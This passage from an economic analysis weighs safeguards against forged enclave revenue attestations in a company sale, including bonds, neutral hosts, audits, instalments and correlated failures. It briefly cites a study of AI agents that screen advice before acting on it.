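Checks made before payment catch some forgeries, so they lower q directly. If half of the low-revenue sellers forge and a check catches 80% of the forgeries, only 10% of low-revenue sellers get one through, and the buyer's belief rises from 75% to 94%. Penalties and checks after payment raise the forging threshold, but they don't stop a seller who forges anyway. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) treats detection like a check before payment, as evidence that the listener has before responding.

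The table starts from the earlier guesses for a server in the seller's office and assumes that every low-revenue seller forges if it pays.

| What the buyer demands | Forging threshold | Share who forge | Belief after a valid attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | $78,000 | 100% | 60% |
| Recent firmware | $78,000 | 100% | 60% |
| Intel and AMD attestations, both from the office | $133,000 | 100% | 60% |
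| A $3m bond, with a 10% chance of detection | $411,000 | 100% | 60% |
| A neutral host with location evidence | $1.4m | 100% | 60% |
| A $3m bond, with a 50% chance of detection | $3.3m | 32% | 83% |
| Two neutral hosts, with separate chances of detection | $3.9m | 3% | 98% |
| $4m held back until an audit that catches 95% of lies | $4.8m | 0% | 100% |

If only 20% of low-revenue sellers would ever forge, every belief below 88% in the table becomes 88%.

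Requiring recent firmware doesn't stop the office seller, who can use an interposer instead. It is still worth demanding, because honest sellers can easily comply and it stops forgers who have only a published software attack. If 20% of low-revenue sellers could forge and half of those forgers relied on such an attack, the requirement would raise the buyer's belief in the claim from 88% to 94%.

The neutral host probably looks worse in the table than it is. Its $1.4m threshold, which is below $2.4m, comes from the estimated price of bribing one technician. But most sellers wouldn't know whom to approach, and approaching the wrong person could end in arrest. If only 2% of low-revenue sellers managed to bribe a technician, the buyer's belief in the claim would be 98.7%. The buyer can also ask whether the host resets its machines before using them. Sakurai mentions that Intel's SGX Factory Reset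 can clear information that a previous holder might later use to forge attestations.

Bonds work only if the chance of detection is high. The buyer should therefore make the bond payable if the claimed revenue turns out to be false, without having to prove how the seller faked it. The two sides also need a neutral party to hold the money and settle disputes. *Paying to Know* (2026) suggests a similar penalty for paid product reviewers, who would lose standing and earning power when later outcomes contradicted them. That penalty suits reviewers who expect more work better than it suits a company owner, who may sell only once.

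Holding back the $4m is the strongest safeguard in the table, but it also needs a penalty. If the audit misses 5% of lies, a forger who faces no penalty can spend $50,000 and expect to gain $200,000. A penalty of about $160,000 would remove this profit. The auditor must be independent, because the buyer controls the books after the sale and gains $4m if revenue is found to be low.

Once most of the payment depends on an audit, the enclave mainly helps the buyer decide which companies to pursue, and the audit determines the price. An audit can't help with claims about facts that never come to light, such as a rival's bid. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) shows that, under some conditions, cheaper verification leaves every listener worse informed, because the speaker stops revealing anything useful beforehand. A seller who knows that an audit is coming might similarly refuse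 to run the revenue program. The buyer can avoid this by making the attestation a condition of the deal.

Splitting a deal into instalments helps if lies can be detected between payments. Suppose a $4m gain arrives in equal instalments, each requires a new claim, and the buyer stops paying once it detects a lie. With a 50% chance of detection at each step, a forger would expect to make $1.85m from a single payment and $150,000 from ten instalments, but lose $50,000 over twenty. With a 10% chance, ten instalments would still earn the forger about $2.2m. If nobody checks between payments, splitting the deal doesn't help, because the forger can use the same key for every claim. Instalments are practical for a supply contract with monthly deliveries, but the sale of a company is hard to split.

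### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the failures are independent. If 10% of low-revenue sellers could forge an Intel attestation and 10% an AMD one, only 1% could forge both under independence, and the buyer's belief would be 99.3%. If the same sellers could forge both, the figure would be 10% and the belief 93.8%. Even if only half of the 10% came from a shared cause, about 5% could forge both, nearly all of them because of that cause, and the belief would be 96.6%.

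Two enclaves backing the same claim often fail for the same reasons. For example, Intel and AMD server chips both use deterministic memory encryption, which exposes them to interposers. If the seller keeps both machines in one office, a single engineer can attack both. The two programs also read the same books, so a second attestation doesn't help if the books are false.

Two neutral hosts are better than two chips, provided that fraud at one can be detected even if fraud at the other is not. The table's $3.9m threshold assumes that each bribed technician has an independent 30% chance of getting caught, which makes the chance of catching at least one 51%. If both are caught or neither is, perhaps because the same contractor services both sites, that chance drops to 30% and the threshold to $2.7m. Nearly three quarters of low-revenue sellers would then forge, and the buyer's belief would be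 only 67%.

Failures can also coincide across deals. The buyer who sees a 20% chance that a secret attack is circulating pays $13.75m, which is fair on average. But an investor who buys fifty companies this way will make about $12.5m if there is no such attack and lose about $37.5m if there is. Investors who can't afford that loss should pay less than the formula suggests, or limit how much they spend on claims that depend on the same chip.

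### The cost of too much doubt

Suppose the true q is 1%, but a nervous buyer assumes 50% and offers $13m. An honest seller who could earn $13.2m by keeping the company will refuse. The company would have been worth $14m to the buyer, so the two sides together lose $0.8m.

The discount can also drive away honest sellers, so offering less may be riskier than offering a fair price. If every honest seller wants at least $13.2m, only forgers will accept $13m, and the buyer will pay $13m for a company worth $10m.

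Agents face the same trade-off. Robinson and colleagues built a system that made models evaluate advice separately before acting on it. This raised the average success rate from about 31% to 67% when the advice was malicious, but lowered it from 91% to about 74% when the advice was honest. On these figures, the system improves the overall success rate only if more than about a third of the advice is malicious, which is a high share for most settings.

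A doubtful buyer should usually ask for a safeguard, such as a bond, before asking for a lower price. A bond costs an honest seller some interest and carries a small but not negligible risk of being forfeited unfairly, while a forger expects to lose much of it. Stephenson and colleagues warn that overly aggressive legal enforcement can penalise innocent people and discourage innovation, and a seller who fears a biased auditor may prefer to accept a lower price.

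The buyer can also pay for an inspection before closing. In Xie's model, a buying agent inspects only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If the seller insists on $13.2m, a buyer who is 75% sure the company is good would refuse to buy without an inspection. A perfect inspection would let the buyer purchase only good companies, for an average gain of $600,000, so it is worth up to that much. If the buyer is 99.3% sure, the same inspection is worth only about $21,000, and a buyer whose accountants charge more than that should accept the attestation.
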